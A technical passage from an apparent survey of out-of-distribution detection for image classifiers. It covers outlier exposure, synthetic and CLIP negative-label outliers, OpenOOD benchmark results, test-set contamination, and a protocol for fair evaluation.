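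In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests with 80 Million Tiny Images, mining made little difference on average. On CIFAR-10, NTOM and ATOM had mean FPR95s of 8.2% and 7.8%, compared with 8.3% for Outlier Exposure and 7.5% for an ordinary background class scored with s1. On CIFAR-100, NTOM and ATOM accepted only about 9% to 10% of LSUN classrooms, compared with 24% for Outlier Exposure, but they accepted about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80% for Outlier Exposure. It is a little surprising that hard outliers helped with the far set (LSUN) and not with the near one (CIFAR-10). NTOM and ATOM used a different architecture (DenseNets), which may explain some of the difference.

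### Synthetic outliers

A developer without a suitable collection can make outliers from the training data, for example by adding noise to the images. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried something similar, the network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before, the same failure as with mismatched resizing.

Kimin Lee and colleagues had more success in 2018 with a GAN, a pair of networks in which one learns to generate images that the other cannot tell from real ones. They trained it to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary and reported that such images can be better outliers for CIFAR than SVHN images. SVHN helped little in the table above, so outperforming it is a modest result. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Lee's group also tuned the classifier and the GAN on samples from each test distribution. Hendrycks's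 group found that using a diverse set of real images was simpler and sufficient.

Other methods generate feature vectors instead of images. VOS, a 2022 method, fits a Gaussian to each class's features, draws samples and keeps only those with very low density. If there is one class, the Gaussian fits exactly and the method keeps a fraction a of the samples, then the outlier density is p(z|i)/a in the low-density region and zero elsewhere. The ratio p(z|i)/p(z|o) therefore equals a throughout that region and is infinite outside it. An ideal discriminator learns only whether the density is below the cut-off, which a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance already shows. Any further benefit must come from how the extra loss changes the features during training.

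Synthetic outliers are perhaps better suited to smaller jobs. Liang and colleagues use them to choose one setting of LogitGap, the number of top logits to include. They create the outliers by interpolating between the features of at most 100 in-distribution images and adding random noise, then pick the number that best separates the outliers from the in-distribution data. A poor imitation of real outliers does less harm here than in training, because it can only affect one number. Synthetic outliers can also supplement real ones, as the scrambled images did for Balanced Energy. MixOE, for instance, blends in-distribution images with real outliers to cover the region between them.

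### Unlabelled deployment data

A system already in use collects inputs from the distribution that the detector has to handle. Most are probably in-distribution, some are outliers, and nobody has labelled which are which. This turns out not to matter for the ideal ranking. If a share α of the unlabelled inputs are outliers, their density is (1 − α) p(x|i) + α p(x|o). A discriminator trained on equal numbers of clean training images and unlabelled inputs has the ideal output

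q(x) = r(x) / [(2 − α) r(x) + α]

which rises strictly with r(x) whenever α is above zero. It is therefore equivalent to p(i|x) for the real outliers. The impossibility results for learning without outliers don't apply either, since the unlabelled data contains samples of the out-distribution.

The signal can be weak. With α = 0.1, an input with a ratio of 0.01 gets q = 0.08, an input with a ratio of 1 gets 0.50, and an input that the outlier distribution could not produce gets 0.53. Clear outliers are easy to separate, but all inputs with ratios above 1 fall between 0.50 and 0.53, where small estimation errors can change their order. The discriminator will also learn any other difference between the two sets, so if the deployed camera is new, the discriminator may learn to recognise the camera.

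Treating the whole mixture as outliers is more harmful in Outlier Exposure, because the same outputs also have to classify images. Suppose there are ten classes, the two losses have equal weight, and α = 0.1. For an in-distribution image of an obvious class, the ideal top probability falls from 1 to 0.57, since nearly half the images like it have a uniform target. This is a good reason to remove the in-distribution images first, which UDG does by clustering the mixed data, according to Liang and colleagues.

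### Describing outliers in words

Vision-language models let us specify the outliers without collecting images. CLIP, the best known, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector h with the vector e_k of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class k.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced maximum concept matching, which applies a softmax to these similarities and takes the largest probability:

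s(x) = max_k exp(cos(h, e_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, e_j)/τ)

where τ is a temperature and both k and j run over the known classes. Liang and colleagues point out that the computation is the same as for the maximum softmax probability. It has the same weakness, because the probabilities add up to one over the known classes.

In *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) show an image of a butterfly that CLIP classifies as a Papillon, a dog breed with wing-shaped ears, when the only labels are dog breeds. Adding the label "butterfly" lowers the probability assigned to the breeds. They credit this idea to earlier work and describe it as "a weaker form of outlier exposure", since it uses the names of outlier classes but no images of them.

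A developer who can't name the likely outliers can take words from a dictionary. NegLabel, introduced by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, works as follows:

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database.
2. Measure the distance from each word's text vector to every class name, and record the 5th percentile of these distances.
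3. Keep the 10,000 words with the largest recorded distances as negative labels.
4. Apply a softmax over the class names and negative labels together, and add up the probabilities of the class names.

The last step needs a small temperature τ. Jiang and colleagues note that CLIP's cosine similarities are typically around 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and 10,000 negative labels, and each image matches exactly one label. With τ = 1, an image that matches a class and an image that matches a negative label both score about 0.091. With τ = 0.01, the first scores 0.99998 and the second scores 0.000002.

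The NegLabel score has the form of a background-class score. Write A for the sum of exp(cos/τ) over the class names and B for the sum over the negative labels. Then

s(x) = A / (A + B) = 1 − B / (A + B)

If we merge all the negative labels into one extra class with logit log B, the last fraction is that class's softmax probability, so the score is 1 − p̂(K+1|x). For a trained background class, this score is s1. Ge and colleagues prefer the largest probability of any single in-distribution label, which has the form of s2.

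| Score | Labels in the softmax | Probability used | Trained counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | Classes only | Largest | m |
| NegLabel, before grouping | Classes and negative labels | Sum over classes | s1 |
| Ge and colleagues' score | Classes and negative labels | Largest over classes | s2 |

These matches are only algebraic. The theorems about ideal solutions don't carry over, because CLIP wasn't trained to separate these classes from these outliers. Reading the NegLabel score as p(i|x) also requires assuming that every label is equally likely and that CLIP is an ideal solution to its training task of matching images with captions. An ideal solution would make exp(cos/τ) proportional to p(x|caption)/p(x). The factor p(x) cancels in the softmax, so the score becomes the probability that x came from one of the classes. The out-distribution is then an even mixture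 of the images that the negative labels describe. Real similarities only approximate this, partly because a cosine can't exceed 1.

Summing the class probabilities and taking the largest one can give different results for outliers that match no label well. Suppose a detector has labels for three dog breeds and a few negative labels. It gives a clear photo of a husky 0.9 for "husky" and 0.1 for the negative labels combined, and it gives a photo of some unlisted object 0.3 for each breed and 0.1 for the negative labels. The breed probabilities sum to 0.9 for both photos, but the largest is 0.9 for the husky and 0.3 for the object. Jiang and colleagues chose the sum because CLIP often confuses similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes, and a dog split evenly between two breeds would score low if only the largest probability counted. Ge and colleagues, who wanted to detect classes missing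 from both lists of labels, report better results with scores based on the largest value. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly advise using s2 when little is known about future outliers.

Jiang and colleagues explain the need for many negative labels with a simple model. Each of M negative labels independently matches an in-distribution image with probability p₁ and an outlier with a higher probability p₂. The gap between the average numbers of matches grows in proportion to M, but the standard deviations grow only in proportion to √M. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.012, counting matches gives an AUROC of about 0.55 for 100 labels and 0.91 for 10,000. Adding real labels should help less than in this model because related words tend to match the same images.

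More labels also mean more accidental matches with in-distribution images. NegLabel therefore divides the negative labels into groups, computes the score in each and averages the results. If A is 1 and two groups have B values of 0 and 2, the average is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67, while the ungrouped score is 1/3. If both B values are 1, the average is 0.5 and the ungrouped score is still 1/3. Grouping limits the effect of a single strong match, even when the image is an outlier that matches only one negative label. The averaged score no longer has exactly the s1 form.

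With CLIP, NegLabel had an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40% on an ImageNet benchmark, better than many methods that train on ImageNet's images. Much recent work tries to choose the negative labels better. *ClusterMine* (2025) also mines text corpora for labels that describe the in-distribution. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) focuses on a mismatch in NegLabel, which selects words by their distance from other words but then compares them with images. *TINS* (2026) avoids the mismatch by averaging the vectors of a few training images per class and choosing WordNet labels far from these averages. This requires some labelled images, which NegLabel does not need.

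*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the selection rules misjudge how words are related, and claims state-of-the-art results after correcting the resulting bias. NegLabel can make this mistake because, with 1,000 classes, its 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest class, so a synonym of a class with few close relatives could become a negative label. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects within an image, has a language model propose the labels and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the class names. Taken literally, this rule is worse, because if the classes are "dog" and "truck", it accepts "puppy" for being far from "truck".

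### What "unseen" means after web-scale pretraining

For a network trained only on CIFAR-10, an unseen class is one with no images in the training data. Ge and colleagues instead call a class unseen if its name is in neither list of labels. Their examples for a dog detector include wolves, rabbits and violins, but CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which almost certainly included all three. With CLIP, the in-distribution is whatever the list of class names describes, so the detector's task is closer to deciding whether an image fits that list than whether it resembles the training data.

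Common benchmarks are easier for CLIP because their outliers are mostly ordinary photographs of things with names, and CLIP has already learned from many similar images. A good score therefore doesn't tell us how CLIP would do on a disease that nobody has described or an image from a faulty sensor. Liang and colleagues say that methods mapping outliers to extra words work mainly for semantic shift. A blurred or badly lit photograph of a dog still fits the word "dog". Even after large-scale pretraining, some outliers have features that look in-distribution, and no choice of words can separate them from in-distribution images.

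### Side effects of training on outliers

Training on example outliers can make the classifier worse at its original task. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with Outlier Exposure, using the TIN-597 images from OpenOOD v1.5 as outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the semantic-shift sets, though not on MNIST. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%.

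Outlier Exposure's ideal output would not cause this loss of accuracy unless p(i|x) is exactly zero, because mixing the class probabilities with the uniform distribution otherwise leaves the order of the classes unchanged. But the margin between classes can become tiny. If a blurred image of a dog has an in-distribution probability of 0.01 and there are ten classes, "dog" gets 0.109 and every other class gets 0.099, so a small error can change the label. A network with a separate output for detection would not have this particular problem, since its classifier has no uniform targets to fit, but Li and colleagues tested accuracy only for Outlier Exposure.

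The effect on accuracy for ordinary images is less consistent. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments with 80 Million Tiny Images, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.8% for the plain classifier, 95.7% with Outlier Exposure and 96.1% for the shared network. On the nine animal classes, the corresponding figures were 96.3%, 97.1% and 97.6%. Outliers from SVHN brought no such gain, and energy fine-tuning with OpenImages lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%. Training on outliers doesn't have to lower accuracy on the original data, but Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test covariate shift, where Li and colleagues found the larger loss.

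Li and colleagues also tested adding an outlier class. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers, and tested it on the remaining classes. The network detected bottles and cans as outliers, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice. They conclude that an outlier class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers.

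Two classes are a very narrow sample of outliers, and a background class can generalise much further when the outliers are varied, as the results with 80 Million Tiny Images show. The failure on hamsters still follows from the choice of outliers. A hamster looks more like a porcupine than like a cup or a skyscraper, so its density ratio is probably high for that out-distribution, and even an ideal discriminator might accept it as in-distribution.

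## Testing a detector on benchmark pairs

The network that flagged bottles and missed hamsters would score well if the outliers were kitchenware and poorly if they were rodents. Any AUROC or FPR95 describes a detector's performance on one pair of datasets, an in-distribution test set and a set of outliers. A benchmark fixes a list of such pairs so that researchers can test different detectors on the same images.

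### The standard pairs

The choice of outliers has varied so much that Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers. Their suite, OpenOOD v1.5, includes about 40 methods and fixes these pairs:

| In-distribution | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
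| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. The suite also has a 200-class version of the ImageNet benchmark for experiments that need less compute.

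OpenOOD v1.5 draws the outliers for training, tuning and testing from separate classes. For CIFAR, the tuning outliers are 1,000 images from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. The first version of OpenOOD let training outliers share classes with the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues admit that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

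### Where the leading methods stand

The May 2026 version of *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares twelve post-hoc scores on the OpenOOD test sets. It uses three ResNet-18 networks for each CIFAR dataset, and a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer for ImageNet. It tunes any adjustable settings on images of random noise instead of real outliers.

The table shows AUROC in percent for nine of the scores. The first three columns are averages over all outlier sets, and the last two are results on the near sets for ImageNet.

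| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.8 | 78.6 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| GEN | 90.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 71.6 | 83.1 |
| ASH | 77.4 | 79.8 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| AdaSCALE | 86.6 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 57.5 | 76.5 |
| fDBD | 92.3 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 66.7 | 80.8 |
| NCI | 90.4 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 82.2 |
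| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized features | 91.4 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 72.6 | 86.1 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 93.1 | 82.3 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 86.2 |

GEN is a score similar to entropy that uses only the most likely classes. AdaSCALE is a successor to Scale. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries, and NCI uses the geometry that features develop late in training. The Vendi Novelty Score measures how much more diverse each class's training features would become if the test input were added. It weights these changes by the predicted class probabilities and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term.

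The Vendi Novelty Score leads in every column, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduces it. Its lead over the relative Mahalanobis distance on NINCO is only 0.07 points before rounding. Scale and AdaSCALE do better than the Vendi score on the ResNet-50, and a relative Mahalanobis score with the same probability weighting does better on the Vision Transformer (88.4% against 87.5%). Speed may matter more than these differences. On the ResNet-50, the Vendi score takes 0.8 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network, while the relative Mahalanobis distance takes 65 milliseconds.

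Averages over networks also hide some complete failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ASH with a ResNet-50 averages 88.7% over the same five ImageNet sets. If ASH did equally well with the ResNet-50 here, it must have averaged about 49% on the two transformers, which is no better than guessing.

*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between two other ImageNet networks, using five far outlier sets. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the mean AUROC was 74.3% for the maximum softmax probability, 86.0% for ASH and 88.1% for Scale. On the transformer Swin-B, the figures were 81.8%, 16.5% and 28.5%. An AUROC of 16.5% means the score separates the groups fairly well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give 83.5%, but a developer with no outliers to test on would not know to reverse it.

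A convolutional feature is usually the average of a map of activations across the image. DAVIS, Hassan and colleagues' own method, instead uses either the map's maximum or its average plus a multiple of its standard deviation. With the second version and a nearest-neighbour detector, Swin-B reached 91.6%. This result can't be compared with the Vendi score's 88.5%, because the networks and outlier sets differ. It also excludes near outliers, which they tested separately.

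On this evidence, the relative Mahalanobis distance on normalized features and the Vendi score are the safer choices for a developer who has not yet chosen a network. ASH and Scale can be excellent on a convolutional network, but developers should test them before relying on them with a transformer.

### Contaminated test sets

All these figures are reliable only if the outliers really are outliers. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve outlier sets for ImageNet-1K and found that many showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. Sometimes the labels overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the labels don't overlap, but the image contains an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

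Suppose that 20% of the supposed outliers are really in-distribution and that a perfect detector scores them like ordinary in-distribution test images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, it accepts 95% of the contaminating images and none of the real outliers. The measured FPR95 is therefore

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.19

An in-distribution test image always outscores a real outlier, but it outscores a contaminating image only half the time. The measured AUROC is

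0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

The table applies the same calculation to each contamination rate that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. All figures are percentages.

| Outlier set | Images with known objects | Perfect detector's FPR95 | Perfect detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 79.2 |
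| C-OOD | 38.2 | 36.3 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 30.5 | 84.0 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9 | 25.6 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 89.9 |
| Textures, four classes removed | 20.0 | 19.0 | 90.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.8 |

With 400 images per set, the contamination rates have standard errors of at most 2.5 percentage points. These rates exclude ambiguous images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

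SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet. Even a detector that was perfect on both SSB-hard and NINCO would have a near-group AUROC of only about 90%.

Real detectors can get better numbers than the table gives for a perfect one. Hassan and colleagues report that Scale on ConvNeXt-B has an AUROC of 90.0% and an FPR95 of 45.6% on Places, compared with 70.3% and 56.5% for a perfect detector. If these are the usual Places images for ImageNet, Scale must be giving low scores to many of the known objects in them. Even if it separated all the real outliers perfectly, ordinary test images would have to outscore the contaminating ones in 83% of pairs. This is plausible, because many of the known objects are small, partly hidden or in the background. Because detectors can give known objects such low scores, the formulas can't be used to correct published results.

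Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose 20% of an outlier test set is contaminated. Detector A accepts 20% of the real outliers and 95% of the contaminating images, so its measured FPR95 is 35%. Detector B accepts 30% of the real outliers but misses most of the background objects, so it accepts only 40% of the contaminating images. Its measured FPR95 is 32%, which makes it look better. Bitterwolf and colleagues show individual cases of this kind. In one image, a Vision Transformer recognises a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside a desert road, and the test counts that as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 does not recognise the pole and rejects the image, and the test counts that as correct.

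When they removed the contaminating images from their Species sample, the Vision Transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and the difference between them look smaller. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent false acceptances were images that contained known objects.

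To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves and removed any in which an object from the thousand known classes was even partly visible. They displayed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions beside each image to remind themselves of the classes. This may have made them slightly more likely to catch objects that a Vision Transformer recognises, but NINCO is still much cleaner than the older sets. They also released 2,715 clean images from their samples of eleven of the older sets.

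### New classes or new appearances

A clean set can still differ from the training data in more than its classes. Photographs from another website may have different framing, lighting or image processing, and a detector can respond to those differences instead of the new class. *ImageNet-OOD* introduces a test set of the same name that limits this problem by taking its outliers from ImageNet-21K, which shares ImageNet-1K's collection process. The selection works as follows:

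1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K, along with every broader or narrower class in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" goes because it includes "ice cream".
2. Remove all organisms, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. It does not list "cattle" under "herbivore", for example.
3. Remove classes that the classifier could reasonably treat as a new variety of a known one. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which makes a cat ambiguous.
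4. Inspect samples from the remaining classes and drop those that people can't reliably tell from a known class, such as violas and violins.

This leaves 31,807 images in 637 classes. A final review for mislabelled images took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person looked at all of them, so some images may still have objects from known classes in the background. The set also can't be used to test how well a detector recognises a new species, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species photographs.

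The table shows mean AUROC, in percent, over 13 convolutional networks. In the first three columns, the task is to detect new classes. In the third, ImageNet-R, a set of known classes in unusual styles, counts as in-distribution. The last column measures failure detection, where the detector should also reject known objects that the classifier mislabels.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD |
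|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |

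On OpenImage-O, ASH beats the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, neither beats it, and no score improves on it by as much as 1 point. This suggests that the newer scores' gains on OpenImage-O came mainly from differences in appearance. But the two outlier sets also contain different classes, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of appearance.

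This sensitivity leads to the errors in the third column. An image of a known class in an unusual style should score higher than a photograph of an unknown object, but with ViM it does so only 36% of the time. The maximum softmax probability does best, at 48%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

A separate experiment compared ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images that were similarly far from the training data. It divided each dataset into 100 groups by each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured in the features of a separate network trained without labels on other data. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD. This controls for difficulty better than comparing whole datasets, but it depends on the separate network measuring changes of style and content on a comparable scale.

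Even zooming in on a photograph can change how a detector ranks it. For one correctly classified ostrich, zooming in lowered the top class probability only from about 100% to 98%, which was still higher than for 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the share of those images that the ostrich outscored under ViM fell from more than 99% to 62%.

The maximum softmax probability has a clear lead in failure detection. The maximum logit ranks ImageNet-OOD images almost exactly as the maximum softmax probability does, and its small gain in detecting new classes comes from giving higher scores to ImageNet images that the classifier gets wrong. Those higher scores help if the system should accept every known object, but they hurt if it should catch the classifier's errors.

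The same ambiguity affects the full-spectrum tests in OpenOOD v1.5, which add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution side. With a ResNet-50 and the maximum softmax probability, the near-group AUROC falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues treat this drop as a serious weakness, but the classifier labels only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution set correctly, so it would have mislabeled many of the low-scoring images anyway.

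### Why rankings change between pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on all their benchmarks. The table gives some of their AUROC results in percent, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
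| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of these six methods on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it is more than 12 points worse than the maximum softmax probability. The ranking can also change within one benchmark. On ImageNet, ViM does much better than the maximum softmax probability on far outliers but worse on near ones.

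The amount of training data also affects which detector does better. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared scores on 16 pairs built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and four other datasets, without using outliers for tuning. The Mahalanobis distance outperformed ODIN on 12 pairs. When they trained the networks on a tenth of the data, it did so on only 3. They attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well.

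They conclude more broadly that no method is consistently better than another. This requires a strict standard of consistency, since ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance each beat the maximum softmax probability on 14 of the 16 pairs with full training data. But the pairs use only three in-distribution datasets, so 14 wins are weaker evidence than they would be in independent trials. The reversal between the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN is stronger evidence that a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

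Two artificial datasets in the same paper show how a reversal can happen even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Each has two in-distribution classes in a plane, and the paper compares the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point. In one dataset, the outliers lie far from the training data and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about the in-distribution points, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance has 100%. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary, and a few stray training points lie close to the outliers. The softmax score has an AUROC of 100% there, and the distance has 32.5%.

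The scores disagree because one estimates the top class probability and the other estimates density, and neither can match the density ratio for every set of outliers. Tajwar and colleagues suggest studying narrower problems, in which the relation between the two datasets is more predictable.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network, which may explain why results on the two clean ImageNet sets appear to conflict. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best result by applying the Mahalanobis distance to a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On ImageNet-OOD, the Mahalanobis distance was 15 points worse than the maximum softmax probability, but those tests used only convolutional networks. It often did worse on other networks on NINCO too, while the relative Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum softmax probability fairly consistently.

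Some NINCO classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so they are not really new to a network pretrained on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no special advantage for such networks on those classes, but they did find that the kind of pretraining matters. Some networks with higher classification accuracy, including several pretrained with CLIP, detected outliers surprisingly badly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* focuses on such differences in representation and training.

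Changing the data augmentation can matter more than changing the score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing ordinary training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, raised ASH's AUROC on ImageNet's near group from 78.2% to 82.2%. ASH and the maximum softmax probability differed by only 2.2 points on the ordinary network. A new score tested on a better-trained network can therefore look like an advance when most of the gain comes from the network.

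### Tuning, training runs and resizing

Access to outliers during tuning can give an advantage to scores with adjustable settings. Tajwar and colleagues repeated their comparison after using outliers to tune ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance. With a tenth of the training data, ODIN beat the maximum softmax probability on all 16 pairs, up from 13, and the Mahalanobis distance beat it on 10, up from 7. With the full data, neither method's number of wins changed.

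A detector can still have an advantage when the tuning and test outliers come from separate classes. OpenOOD's tuning outliers for ImageNet come from the same collection as one of its test sets, OpenImage-O, and may share its photographic style. Tuning on random noise avoids that problem but may produce settings that work poorly on photographs, as the Vendi paper acknowledges. The choice of tuning data sometimes makes no difference. The Vendi paper's CIFAR-10 averages for ASH and nearest neighbours match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places, although the two papers describe different tuning data.

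Training outliers can also favour a particular test set. In OpenOOD v1.5, Outlier Exposure has an AUROC of 88.3% on CIFAR-100's near group, compared with 80.3% for the maximum softmax probability. On the far group, Outlier Exposure has 81.4%, and several methods that use no example outliers score higher. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. The classes do not overlap, but the test still measures detection of familiar kinds of outliers more than detection of unfamiliar ones.

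Random variation between training runs is small for some scores and large for others. Over three runs on CIFAR-10's near group, the standard deviation was 0.25 points for the maximum softmax probability and 2.4 for the Mahalanobis distance. For OpenGAN, which trains a generative network to help with detection, it was 7.7 points on the near group and 15.5 on the far group. A single run could make OpenGAN look either useful or worse than guessing. The ImageNet-1K results have no standard deviations because they come from one network per architecture.

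Post-hoc scores should be compared on the same networks, one network at a time. Suppose one score gets 87, 88 and 89 on three networks and another gets 87.5, 88.5 and 89.5. The second score is better by half a point on every network, even though the means seem too close to separate when each score has a standard deviation of 1. Three networks are still too few to be sure that the advantage would hold on other networks.

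Image resizing can make a test far too easy, just as it can spoil training outliers. Early papers often used LSUN-R and TIN-R, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues excluded both because the images have obvious artefacts, but Hassan and colleagues still included the resized LSUN images in their CIFAR tests in 2026. A simple check is to resize some in-distribution images in the same way. If their scores drop as far as those of the outliers, the test is measuring the resizing.

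### A protocol for testing

1. **Fix the kind of shift.** Before choosing datasets, decide whether the detector should accept a drawing of a known class and whether it should reject a known object that the classifier mislabels. If drawings should pass, include some on the in-distribution side.

2. **Tune without the test outliers.** Choose all settings, and the point at which training stops, using separate data. Held-out outlier classes from a collection that the test does not use are better than classes from a test collection. Then leave the settings alone.

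3. **Include near and far sets.** Add some trivial inputs as well, such as black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 synthetic tests and count one as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. ViM and both Mahalanobis scores each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, despite often doing well on photographs.

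4. **Check for contamination.** Look through a few hundred random images from each outlier set for known objects, and remove them if there are many. Class names are not enough, because they don't reveal what is in the background. Apply the resizing check at the same time.

5. **Repeat over training runs.** Use at least three networks with different random seeds, and a second architecture if the method is supposed to work on more than one. Include the maximum softmax probability of each network as a baseline, and report classification accuracy if the method changes the training.

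6. **Report each set separately.** An average over OpenOOD's six CIFAR sets gives far outliers two thirds of the weight. Where the outliers have class labels, show the results by class too. The Mahalanobis distance with a Vision Transformer has the best mean FPR95 on NINCO, yet it accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of donuts. NINCO has about 92 images per class, so a class-level rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and small differences between classes mean little.

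## Setting the rejection rule and the threshold

A detector that does well in testing still needs a threshold that suits its purpose, so the developer must first decide whether to reject out-of-distribution inputs, inputs the classifier would mislabel, or both.

### Outliers or errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detectors in safety-critical systems should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong, a task called failure detection. They regard out-of-distribution detection as a proxy for this task.

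One of their reasons is that the boundary of the in-distribution is unclear. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step is an obvious place to start calling the images out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

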